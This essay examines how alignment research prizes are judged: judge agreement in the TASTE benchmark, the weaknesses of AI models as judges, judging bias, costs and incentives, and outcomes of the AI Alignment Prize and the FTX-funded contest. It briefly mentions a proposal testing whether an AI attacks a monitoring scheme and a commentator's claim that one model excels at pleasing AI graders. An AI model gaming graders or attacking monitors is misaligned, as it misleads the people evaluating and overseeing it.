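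Before the discussions, a researcher from one pair and a researcher from the other preferred the same one of two proposals for a question 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, where it was 68%. At medium confidence it was 42%.

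Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, had scored them at least two points apart with strong confidence. That researcher's preference became the correct answer, or label. A few proposals appeared in many pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten, which cut the benchmark from 166 pairs to 92.

Baig and colleagues had to estimate indirectly how well a person would do on these pairs, because in 74 of them the two proposals answered different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both. For each proposal, they took a score from researchers who had not discussed it with the one who set the label, then compared the two scores. Excluding seven ties, the labelled winner scored higher in 77% of pairs. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they report 83% in their summary.

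The 77% may slightly understate agreement, because it mixes the scores of people who use the scale differently. But it is too optimistic as a guide to contests. It covers only pairs in which one confident researcher saw a large difference, while prize judges must also decide close calls. The researchers also tested their filters on the same data they filtered, which tends to inflate the result. The labels depend on few people, with one researcher supplying 38 of the 92 and three supplying 79.

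All the proposals were for empirical research, such as measuring whether an AI system attacks a monitoring scheme more successfully after seeing the scheme operate. Researchers might agree less about a conceptual essay, where no planned experiment would settle who was right.

Transcripts of the discussions give some idea of why the researchers disagreed.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
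| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

More careful reading and better-informed judges could remove about a third of these disagreements. The judge who defended ARC's verdict on P's proposal while looking at a different proposal made this kind of mistake. But the two largest causes are differences of opinion about AI and about which research is worth doing, and these can remain even when judges understand an entry fully.

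In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The timetable allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals, which matches the reader's figure. Judges of a prize with a few serious finalists can spend far longer on each, which should at least reduce misreadings.

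### What more judges can add

Agreement between judges is not the same as accuracy. If two judges each pick the better of two entries with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 77% would then mean that each judge is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% that each is right about 62% of the time. But two judges who share a mistaken belief can agree on every entry and be wrong about many of them. A sponsor whose judges agree closely has learned that their verdicts are repeatable, which is worth knowing, but not that the verdicts are good.

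The same assumption about independence decides how much a sponsor gains from a larger panel. For the sake of an example, take a judge who really is right 77% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. With p as the accuracy of one judge, the probability is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.457 + 0.409 ≈ 0.87.

For five judges the corresponding sum gives about 0.92. Two extra judges remove more than 40% of the errors, and four remove almost two-thirds.

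Now suppose that the judges share a blind spot. In 15 of every 100 decisions, the same mistaken belief leads them all to choose wrongly. In the other 85, each is right about 90.6% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge's overall accuracy is still 0.85 × 0.906 ≈ 77%, so nobody could detect the shared blind spot from individual records.

| Judges voting | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with the shared blind spot |
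|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 87% | 83% |
| 5 | 92% | 84% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 85% |

Going from one judge to five now adds 7 points instead of 15, and no panel of such judges, however large, can do better than 85%. One outsider who saw the mistake would lose the vote four to one, so including an outsider in a panel of five helps in these cases only if the outsider can persuade the others.

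Averaging scores runs into the same limit. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the average of n judges is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent judges, and a thousand are worth about two.

Nobody has published an estimate of ρ for alignment judges, but it is probably high because the field is small and its members read the same forums and often work for the same few organizations. Discussion before a vote helps judges catch misreadings, but it also makes their errors less independent.

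Sponsors can get both benefits by recording each judge's opinion before and after discussion. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) did this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, in which experts rated 951 critiques of arguments about AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects. Raters who differed widely discussed the critique, and any who had overlooked something could add a new rating, but the original stayed in the data. A contest that kept both sets of ratings could show how often discussion changed the result.

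### AI models as judges

Sponsors have reason to want an AI judge, because it costs little and can read every entry. But on the 92 pairs in *TASTE*, the best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. The other 18 models' results were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Even the 60% could be luck. Someone tossing a coin for each of 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% 95% of the time. If 19 models only guessed, independently, there would be roughly an even chance that the best of them reached 60%. But Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, which suggests it had some real ability. It also improved when it scored proposals one at a time, from 46% to 58%.

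Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions right, compared with 60% overall. If both figures come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the 18 pairs that answered the same question right. That would be a problem for contests, where all the entries usually answer the same question.

The likely reason is that the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question. The judges and the models had the same instructions from the researchers, which said that all the proposals answered well enough and that judges should concentrate on the ideas. Yet the question seemed to drive the models' predictions in 42% of cases when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when they answered different questions. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points. A contest judge needs to consider whether an entry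 is on topic, but could do so before asking a model about the quality of the idea.

Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. They averaged the probabilities from both orders to cancel this out, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to score worst. Examples of researchers' earlier preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggested that they often used the examples for shortcuts, such as noticing which techniques a particular researcher liked.

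Being generally capable does not seem to make a model good at this kind of judgment. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could match people, given how well Fable 5 did on pairs from different questions.

The comparison with people is not entirely fair to the models. In the *TASTE* discussion, a reader pointed out that the researchers could revise their opinions after talking to a colleague, while the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Before talking, the researchers hardly agreed with each other either, so the benchmark doesn't show that a model is a worse judge than one researcher working alone.

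Models have done better on narrower questions. Cooper and colleagues asked them to rank critiques of the same argument and compared the rankings with an expert's scores, which ran from 0 to 1. When a model put two critiques in the wrong order, the error was the gap between their expert scores; otherwise it was zero. The average error was 0.173 for random ranking and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model in 2025. Stronger models generally did better, although extra reasoning made little difference.

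Model judges could still fail in crude ways. One argument tried to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique mistakenly objected that the first premise already contains an "ought." That premise only reports what she believes, and the moral claim enters with the second premise, that all her beliefs are true. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

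The critiques may also have been too easy to rank. Models wrote about half of them, and those were disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the experts wrote themselves were almost always strong. A model could therefore do well partly by recognizing style. One expert, Emery Cooper, also supplied most of the ratings, so the results mainly show how well a model predicts her judgment.

Models can do better than people on problems where experiments can show which answer is right. *TasteVal* (2026) gave models and 24 human experts a choice of experiments to run on eight AI research problems, and measured how much computation they needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model in that setting finds out during the task whether its last idea worked, whereas the only feedback in an expert-judged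 prize is the judges' opinions.

These results suggest that how a sponsor should use models depends on the contest. ARC mostly asked whether a counterexample defeated a proposal, which resembles the critiques that models ranked fairly well. A model could draft such objections for people to check. Deciding which of two research directions deserves $50,000 is closer to the task in *TASTE*, and a sponsor has no good reason yet to leave that decision to a model, or to let one discard entries that no person has read.

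Using many models would not easily solve the problem. Thirteen independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would be needed to match one who is right 77% of the time, and 13 copies of the same model are far from independent.

Models also lean toward certain kinds of research. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compared the research directions that models chose with those that papers' authors had proposed. Where the two differed, the models repeatedly favored scaling up or generalizing existing results. If models judge research the way they choose it, an essay that proposes to rethink the problem could be at a disadvantage.

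Entrants can exploit such preferences, especially with a model's help. Zvi Mowshowitz, who helped judge the AI Alignment Prize, writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but entrants who know which model will read their essays have a clear incentive to try hundreds of versions on it before submitting one.

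### Which way judges lean

Random disagreement among judges hurts some entrants and helps others, and a larger panel reduces its effect. Adding similar judges doesn't remove a bias, which raises or lowers the same kind of entry every time.

Critics of alignment contests mention bias toward the sponsor's research taste more often than any other bias. The evidence from the contests themselves is circumstantial. Sponsors have chosen judges who share their outlook, but nobody has had a panel with different views judge the same entries. *TASTE* offers firmer evidence that the choice of judges determines some verdicts, since almost half of the disagreements between researchers came from their expectations about AI or from what they valued in research.

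*TASTE* also reflects its sponsor's taste. It instructed the researchers to judge as if they were mentors in Anthropic's fellowship program, and defined the top score partly as an idea that would make a good post on Anthropic's research blog. The proposals had already passed a filter that favored those similar to proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Baig and colleagues thought this filter made the proposals better but less novel. Any benchmark of research judgment has to adopt some standard, but under this one a model could lose points for a different, defensible view of what matters.

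There is better evidence from other fields of research on how judges treat novelty and their own specialties. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 150 medical research proposals to 142 researchers, with the authors' names hidden. Each researcher scored about 15 proposals, for a total of 2,130 scores. They gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field of expertise.

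Judges in the experiment were harder on work close to their own expertise, contrary to the usual fear that they favor it. Specialists may see more of what is wrong with a familiar idea. If alignment judges do the same, a contest whose judges all specialize in one approach could be hardest on entries that follow it and easier on entries that don't. The experiment was in medicine, where proposals lead to measurements, so the size of the effect in alignment is unknown. The penalty for novelty is more worrying for conceptual prizes, which usually exist because the familiar ideas have failed.

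Judges may also follow an argument more easily, and trust it more, when it uses their own terms. The contests' only evidence for this is remarks by organizers and judges. Open Philanthropy's organizer, for example, admitted that its panel might miss a good point made in an unfamiliar style. A sponsor could test this by having a few entries rewritten in another field's language, with the argument unchanged, and giving the two versions to different judges. None of the studies above tried that.

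The evidence on polish comes from outside the contests. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written research proposals with human papers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Good presentation is therefore a weaker sign of a good idea than it was when writing well took effort. The experts still noticed the gap in expected success, so they were not completely misled by polish.

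Reviewers of untested ideas can still be fooled. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written by either a person or an AI model. When reviewers scored the finished projects, the AI ideas fell much further below their original scores on paper than the human ideas did. Judges of conceptual essays cannot make this check, because nobody can carry out the idea before the prize is due. *TASTE* cannot reveal a bias toward polish, because a model had edited all its proposals to the same format and length.

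When judges can see who wrote something, the author's reputation has a large effect on their verdict, at least in economics. In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers the same finance paper, co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher, and varied which name, if any, appeared on it. When reviewers saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the little-known researcher's.

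No alignment contest has measured how much knowing an entry's author affects its score, and hiding names may not be enough in a field where people recognize each other's ideas. After some early ratings, Cooper and colleagues began hiding the source of each critique because knowing it could influence the score, but raters could often still tell whether a model had written it. A sponsor can check how well its precautions work by asking judges to guess each entry's author after they score it.

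## Counting the costs for sponsors, judges and entrants

A second panel or a longer discussion makes verdicts more reliable but takes more of the judges' time. Sponsors publish what they pay in prizes but rarely say how many hours went into a contest. In the comments on Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement of the last AI Alignment Prize winners, an organizer still considered the prize a good way to spend money and thought that "the main cost is time."

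The following account uses the actual prize money but assumed hours, with one hour of judging and 25 hours of an entrant's work per entry.

| Contest | Prize money | Prize money per entry | Judges' hours | Entrants' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK prize | $274,000 | $1,390 | 197 | 4,925 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | $225,000 | $1,670 | 135 | 3,375 |
| AI Alignment Awards | $66,000 | $560 | 118 | 2,950 |
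| AI Alignment Prize | About $60,000 | $600 | 99 | 2,475 |

On these assumptions, entrants put in nearly seven years of full-time work across the four contests, and the prizes paid them about $46 an hour.

The averages cover rounds with very different payouts per entry. The AI Alignment Prize paid $375 per entry in its first round and $2,000 in its fourth, which had a quarter as many entries and more prize money. The ELK figure excludes the $11,000 that ARC awarded for proposals made before the contest.

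Sponsors also have to pay to run the contest. Open Philanthropy gave AI Alignment Awards $75,000 over a year and a half, and the prizes came to about $66,000. If the group had no other money, it had roughly $9,000 left to advertise two contests, run a website and compensate seven judges, so most of the judges' time would have been unpaid.

### What an entrant earned per hour

The figure of 25 hours comes from Holden Karnofsky alone, who estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. He spent about half of that time reading ARC's report, looking for counterexamples and writing up a first batch of rough ideas. His ELK proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had been eligible.

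If every entry took the 20 to 30 hours that Karnofsky spent, ARC's prizes would come to between $46 and $70 an hour. This is only an illustration, since a newcomer might have needed longer than Karnofsky, who had little technical training but had talked about AI safety for years, including with the head of ARC. His hours also covered more than one proposal, so this rate is too low. The calculation can also be done per person instead of per proposal. The 25 entrants in the first round shared $70,000, or $2,800 each, which is $93 to $140 an hour at 20 to 30 hours per person.

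Few entrants earned close to the average. An entrant who won $5,000 for 25 hours of work made $200 an hour, while 141 of the 197 proposals won nothing.

Karnofsky did not consider all 25 of his hours a sacrifice. Much of the work felt like leisure, and he could do some of it on walks. He mainly wanted to understand the problem, and he thought he had. Someone who turned down paid work to spend the same time on an entry would lose income.

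Entrants to the AI Alignment Prize described very different amounts of work. One winner developed an idea over a few months, at 5 to 10 hours a week, alongside coursework and unrelated research. The same person spent about 13 hours on a second piece: 5 solving the problem, 3 formalizing the solution and 5 making it presentable. Someone who worked on the LessWrong site never entered because he expected to need about a month to produce anything that could win. A month is about 160 working hours, so even the fourth round's unusually high average of $2,000 would have paid him $12.50 an hour.

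### What the judges' hours were worth

The Alignment Research Center did not have time to correct its mistakes, but none of the four contests appears to have published its total judging time. The cost of judging depends on how long a judge needs for each of the 197 entries and what that judge's time is worth. Nobody knows what the time is worth, so the table uses a low guess and a high one.

| Time per entry | Total hours | Cost at $100 an hour | Cost at $500 an hour |
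|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 49 | $4,900 | $24,600 |
| 1 hour | 197 | $19,700 | $98,500 |
| 3 hours | 591 | $59,100 | $295,500 |

These figures are for one judge per entry, and a second judge would double them. At three hours per entry and $500 an hour, judging costs more than the prizes did. Three hours is reasonable for a proposal that a judge has to understand, try to break and perhaps discuss with its author. Besides replying to emailed outlines, the Alignment Research Center promised to try to answer every clarifying question in the comments.

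The high guess may be closer for people who can judge alignment theory. A commenter on the AI Alignment Prize called senior researchers the "most bottlenecked resource in the field" and doubted that money could do much about the shortage. By the estimate in the table's last row, ARC would have used about 15 weeks of full-time work by people who could otherwise have studied the problem themselves. Some of that time would still have helped their research, since ARC's researchers already spent much of their working time looking for ways to break proposals.

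Essay contests take less time per entry but may need more readers. The *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page includes a warning about essays over 5,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person needs 20 minutes to read an essay of that length and 45 hours to read 135 of them. If four judges had read all 135 and eight had read 24 finalists, the most judges permitted in each case, the reading alone would have taken 244 hours.

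### Cheap text and the cost of screening

The work of writing an entry used to discourage people from sending judges weak ones. Someone who values their time at $50 an hour and needs 25 hours to write an entry gives up $1,250, so a $5,000 prize is worth pursuing only if the chance of winning is at least 25%. If a language model cuts the work to two hours, the entry costs $100 and a 2% chance is enough. A judge who spends an hour on each entry with a 2% chance of winning will read for 50 hours, on average, to find one winner.

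All four alignment contests had closed by mid-2023, so evidence about later years comes from research repositories and funders. Monthly submissions to arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. Gault (2026) reports that they nearly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the research meets its standards, but it attributes much of the increase to low-value papers that AI makes easy to write.

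ArXiv's volunteer moderators could not keep up, so in late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. The Decoder notes that such articles used to be rare and good but had become some of the easiest for AI "paper factories" to produce. They are also the papers most like a conceptual prize essay, because they don't require an experiment. In 2026 arXiv began requiring newcomers to get an endorsement from an established author, announced one-year bans for people who submitted AI slop, and limited everyone to two submissions a month. The chair of its editorial advisory council said that a fairly small share of authors was taking up much of the moderators' time, so good papers could wait days or weeks.

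SocArXiv, a similar repository for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that it did this to relieve its moderators and gain time to write a policy. An alignment contest would struggle to do the same because all its entries are about AI.

Research funders have also received many more applications. Smith (2026), in *Funding Forward*, cites a 57% increase since 2022 and notes that the US National Institutes of Health and China's science ministry have barred applications that AI substantially developed. Applications for the European Research Council's early-career grants rose by 60% in a year, to 7,710, and the expected success rate fell from 8.8% to 4.8%.

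Besides AI, wider eligibility could also help explain the European figures. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) notes that the council had extended eligibility from researchers two to seven years past their doctorate to those up to ten years past it. But applications for its grants to established researchers grew by 37% between 2024 and 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026), so early-career eligibility can't account for all of the growth.

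Some funders have tried to save reviewers' time by letting AI do the first reading. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI eliminated half of the applications to a British call for cybersecurity research before a person had read them. Ten days later, the magazine's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that after a backlash, CRANE, which ran the call, would look at all the applications again, losing the time it had hoped to save.

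*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) gives a better idea of how much such screening can do. It compared six models' scores for 2,267 British grant applications with those of the original reviewers and panel members, using rank correlation. This is 1 when two raters put the applications in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The best model's correlation with individual reviewers averaged 0.19, compared with 0.24 among the reviewers themselves. Its correlation with final panel members was 0.14, compared with an average of 0.38 among the members.

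Yusuf suggests that models could help pick out the weakest applications early but should not replace the final panel. The models tested were small ones that anyone can download, far less capable than the best of 2026, but the previous section's results suggest that greater general ability may not help much with judging research.

### How noisy judging weakens effort

Judges' errors also give entrants less reason to work on their entries, because improving an entry does less for its chances when the result is partly random.

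Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out the size of this effect for two workers competing for a promotion. Each worker's output is a level they choose, at a cost, plus luck. The same mathematics applies to two essays if each score is the essay's quality plus a random error by the judges. With qualities μ₁ and μ₂, the first essay wins with probability

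P = G(μ₁ − μ₂),

where G is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two errors. A small improvement matters only if the essays would otherwise have come out almost level. For evenly matched entrants, the reward for one more point of quality is therefore

(W₁ − W₂) × g(0),

where W₁ and W₂ are the prizes for winning and losing, and g(0) is the probability density of a tie. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s in each score, the difference between them has standard deviation s√2, and

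g(0) = 1 / (2s√π) ≈ 0.28 / s.

If the winner gets $10,000 more than the loser and s is 10 points, an extra point of quality is worth about $282. If s is 20, it is worth $141, so doubling the noise halves the incentive.

How much effort this discourages depends on what improvements cost. If the first extra point costs $20 and each later point costs $20 more than the one before, both entrants stop after about 14 points in the first case and 7 in the second. Each entrant wins half the time in both cases, but in the second the sponsor pays the same prizes for half the improvement.

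A sponsor can recover some of this effort by paying for more judging. Averaging the scores of four judges halves the part of s that comes from the judges if their errors are independent, but it takes four times as many hours. The gain is smaller if the judges share blind spots, and adding judges doesn't reduce the effect of an entrant's luck in finding a good idea.

The halving rule has limits. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, note that with very little noise, contestants start to drop out and effort falls again. They also show that a larger variance does not always reduce effort. Effort is sure to fall, whatever the prizes and the number of contestants, only if the noise becomes more spread out across its whole range, as it does when s doubles for normal errors.

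### Who responds to a threshold

For a threshold prize of V, where the bar is b and the entry's quality is μ, the reward for one more point is

(V / s) × φ((b − μ) / s),

where φ is the standard normal density, about 0.40 at zero. The next table applies this to a $5,000 prize.

| Quality of the entry | Value of one more point, s = 10 | Value of one more point, s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At the bar | $199 | $100 |
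| 10 points below | $121 | $88 |
| 20 points below | $27 | $60 |
| 30 points below | $2 | $32 |

With accurate judges, the prize motivates people close to the bar and hardly anyone else. Someone 30 points below the bar has almost no reason to improve because they will lose anyway, and someone 30 points above it has almost none because they will win anyway. Noisier judging weakens the incentive for people at the bar but strengthens it for people far from it, because a weak entry might win and a strong one might lose.

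In a rank-order contest, the entrants with the most reason to work are those competing for the last paid places. The quality needed to win those places depends on the field, so even a weak field has something to compete for, whereas a fixed standard doesn't motivate entrants if none of them expect to reach it. But entrants in a rank-order contest have to guess how good their rivals are, while ARC's entrants could check their proposals against a published list.

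Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, calculated where to set a bar to get the most effort from equally able contestants. If everyone who passes gets the same prize, the best bar is the most likely level of performance. With normally distributed errors, about half the contestants would pass. ARC gave prizes to 32 of 197 proposals, or 16%. If its entrants had been equally able, its bar would have been about one standard deviation too high, and an extra point of performance would have raised an entrant's chance of a prize by only about 60% as much as at the best bar.

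ARC didn't necessarily make a mistake, because the model assumes a sponsor who wants effort and does not care how much of the prize budget is spent. ARC wanted ideas that took something new to break, and paying half of the entrants at least $5,000 each would have cost nearly $500,000.

Drugov and colleagues also found that the best way to divide the money depends on how luck is distributed. If it is normally distributed, one large prize for the best entry above the bar produces the most effort. If luck occasionally puts someone very far ahead, as a brilliant idea might, it is better to give equal prizes to everyone who passes, because a little more work can still get an entry over the bar but will rarely make it the best.

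These models assume that people have already decided to enter. An organizer of the AI Alignment Prize thought people usually won't work for a chance of money unless the sum is "stupidly large," and feared that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries.

### When the sponsor cannot pay

In September 2022 Beckstead announced that the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, would award prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its beliefs about AI. The fund estimated a 15% chance that losing control of AGI would cause a catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Moving that estimate down to 7% or up to 35% would earn $500,000, and moving it below 3% or above 75% would earn the full $1.5 million. The fund also guaranteed at least three prizes of $50,000 and three of $15,000, unless it awarded some of the larger ones.

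The fund would not read every entry. Entrants had to publish their work, and the fund would rely partly on people it trusted to point out work that deserved attention. A separate panel of forecasters with strong records would review some of the popular entries and could trigger additional awards if the fund had overlooked someone. This would have saved judges a great deal of time, but an entrant could work for months without any judge reading the result.

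Under the terms, entrants also bore the risk of not being paid, since they agreed that FTX's charitable arm and its affiliates would not be liable for any damages related to the contest or the prizes. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, more than a month before the deadline. The fund's staff had resigned, and Beckstead added a note that it now seemed "very unlikely that these prizes will be paid out."

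In *Will AI Worldview Prize funding be replaced*, an entrant asked whether another funder would step in. The entrant had already spent a couple of weeks on research, had planned to spend five more, and expected many others to be in the same position. If a sponsor has a probability d of failing, every expected reward is multiplied by 1 − d, including the reward for another hour's work. Entrants who doubt that a sponsor can pay therefore have reason to do less work or not enter at all.

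Open Philanthropy (2022) soon announced its own contest, because people had already put in a lot of time and it did not want that work wasted. Work posted since September 23 would be eligible, so nobody had to hold back a finished essay. Open Philanthropy stressed that this was a new contest, with less money, different judges and different conditions for winning.

The $225,000 it paid was slightly more than the $195,000 the Future Fund had guaranteed, but entrants who had hoped for one of the Future Fund's much larger prizes could now win at most $50,000. They also had to wait until September 29, 2023, nine months after the original deadline, for Schukraft to announce the winners. Anyone who had written an essay to move the Future Fund from its published 15% now had to persuade a panel whose members started from widely different estimates.

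## Finding out what the prizes produced

A prize can pay for excellent work and still achieve nothing if the winners would have done the same work without it. The sponsor hopes to buy work that people would otherwise have done later or not at all.

A prize might produce new ideas, bring new people into the field or draw attention to a problem. To check whether ideas are new, a sponsor can compare them with what existed before the announcement, such as half-finished drafts and its own notes on approaches it had considered. It can also follow entrants for a few years to see who stays in the field. Comparing entrants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost would measure only the effect of winning, since someone who just missed one of ARC's prizes had also studied the problem because of the contest. To measure the effect of the contest itself, a sponsor would need a group of similar people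 who never heard of it. Attention is easy to count, but sponsors usually publicize the problem and the prize together, so it is hard to tell which one people responded to.

None of the four main contests appears to have published a study of this kind. The evidence is mostly what participants said at the time and what some of them did later.

### Four rounds of the AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize opened in November 2017 with a planned fund of $5,000. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) received over 40 entries, many more than they had hoped for, and tripled the fund. The first prize went to Scott Garrabrant for *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which sorts the failures that can arise from optimizing a stand-in measure instead of the real goal.

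| Round | Dates | Entries | Entries per month | Paid | First prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 3 to December 31, 2017 | Over 40 | 21 | $15,000 | Scott Garrabrant, $5,000 |
| 2 | January 15 to April 1, 2018 | 37 | 15 | $15,000 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, $5,000 |
| 3 | April 15 to June 30, 2018 | 12 | 5 | $10,000 | Vanessa Kosoy, $7,500 |
| 4 | July 15 to December 31, 2018 | 10 | 2 | $20,000 | Alexander Turner, $7,500; Abram Demski and Garrabrant, $7,500 |

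After the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) suspected that two and a half months was too short, so they gave entrants more than twice as long for the next round. Entries fell again. The organizers had also begun to allow only one entry per person, which slightly exaggerates the last drop, but entries were clearly declining even allowing for that change.

The quality of the winners didn't fall as participation shrank. In the fourth round, Demski and Garrabrant won for *Embedded Agency*, a series about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Turner won for a way of limiting an AI's side effects by penalizing changes in its ability to achieve other goals. Mowshowitz and Slepnev thought the prize had stimulated a lot of good work, but they closed it because participation kept shrinking.

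By then they had made 17 awards to 14 people. Garrabrant, Kosoy and Turner won or shared eight of the awards, worth $38,000 of the $60,000.

### Would the winners have done the work anyway?

Everitt and Hutter won the second round with a 67-page paper on the ways learning agents can become misaligned. One reader commented on the results announcement (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018) that they did not see the point of rewarding a paper that was already in the works and happened to come out during the contest.

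The main reply apparently came from Christiano, the funder, since its writer said he would otherwise have kept the money. He wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, whether or not a prize had prompted the work. He also expected bad effects if only work that would not have been done without the prize could win, because every winner would have to make it look as though the prize had made the difference. He already wished there were less pressure of that kind. Another commenter pointed out that the contest was meant to raise the prestige of useful work, which required people to trust that winners were chosen for usefulness.

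An organizer asked how a rule could exclude papers like the 67-page one. The answer was that explicit rules were a bad idea "for goodheart related reasons", meaning that entrants would satisfy the rule without serving its purpose. Garrabrant had won the first round with an entry on this problem.

Christiano's reply is a good argument against choosing winners by whether the prize caused their work. A sponsor can still try to find out whether it did, for instance by asking winners after paying them, when they have less to gain from a flattering answer.

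Some winners volunteered information about how the prize had affected their work. When a reader of the first-round results asked whether the entries would have appeared without the prize, Garrabrant answered that *Goodhart Taxonomy* probably would not have. It had been in his drafts folder for months, about 20% written. He added that finishing it got him writing in public and led to his other posts since then. One of his readers later worked with him to turn part of the taxonomy into a paper for people outside AI safety, and entered it in the second round.

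Kosoy said something similar about her essay that won the third round, in which she explained her research program and the reasons behind it. She usually avoided publishing anything without substantial theorems, but such an essay seemed suitable for the prize. She thought she would probably not have written it without the prize, or would have written it much later. She later considered it worth her time regardless of the money.

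These accounts show that the prize changed what Garrabrant and Kosoy wrote, even though both already worked on alignment. The organizers listed both under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. A critic in the last round's comments complained that most winners would be people who would have done their work anyway, and that after the first round the prize had become money for the best recent work. The affiliations that the organizers listed in the first two rounds fit that description, since people without one received only $5,000 of the $30,000. But for established researchers, the additional work may be the clear explanation that they would otherwise have put off.

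Another commenter said that no winner seemed to have a full-time project outside alignment. Turner replied that he had been doing research on molecule design and finishing his coursework when he developed the idea that won him second prize in the third round. He had no research funding during the school year and worked part of the time as a teaching assistant. So the prize did reach someone without a paid position in the field. But Turner had also used the idea in an application to a research center and as his final project for a statistics course, so he had other reasons to develop it.

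If the pieces by Garrabrant and Kosoy were the contest's only additional work, the prize money works out to $30,000 per piece. That estimate is surely too pessimistic, because most winners never said what they would have done without the prize, and losing entries can be additional work too. A sponsor can't measure additional work by counting entries either. After the first round, one researcher asked to enter a paper that was already online and due to appear in a book. Another entrant had spent a couple of months expanding a two-page article.

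### Was a year long enough?

At first the prize encouraged beginners. One reader of the first-round results reported putting real effort into alignment because of the prize, and was confident that money was not the reason. The reader guessed that the prize showed amateurs that serious researchers wanted their ideas. The original announcement had made no impression, but the reader's mind changed on seeing that one of the winners was someone they had argued with on the forum and considered an equal.

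A year later, the winning entries were discouraging people from entering. One commenter estimated that about 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research had entered early on, then given up because the winning work looked more polished than anything they could produce. This number is a guess, based only on the difference between the numbers of entries in the first and last rounds. But other readers also said they no longer felt it was worth entering, and one had considered writing more for the prize but never did.

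A defender of the prize thought the critics had expected too much too soon. He conceded that paying top researchers for what they would have done anyway was, by itself, "burning cash," but said the purpose was to change what people expected. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, a sponsor should expect to pay those people until other promising researchers see that the money is reliable and spend the time needed to compete, which might take more than a year of prizes. He wanted sponsors to commit in advance to keep paying, though he acknowledged this would be expensive, so that someone with an idea that needed six months of thought could count on a reward at the end.

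The timetable supports his view. Before the fourth round, people had less than three months between a round's announcement and its deadline, and the organizers never guaranteed another round. Some people had nevertheless begun to plan around the prize by the time it closed. One had missed the fourth deadline and was looking forward to the fifth. A doctoral student had hoped the prize would motivate them to write up future results.

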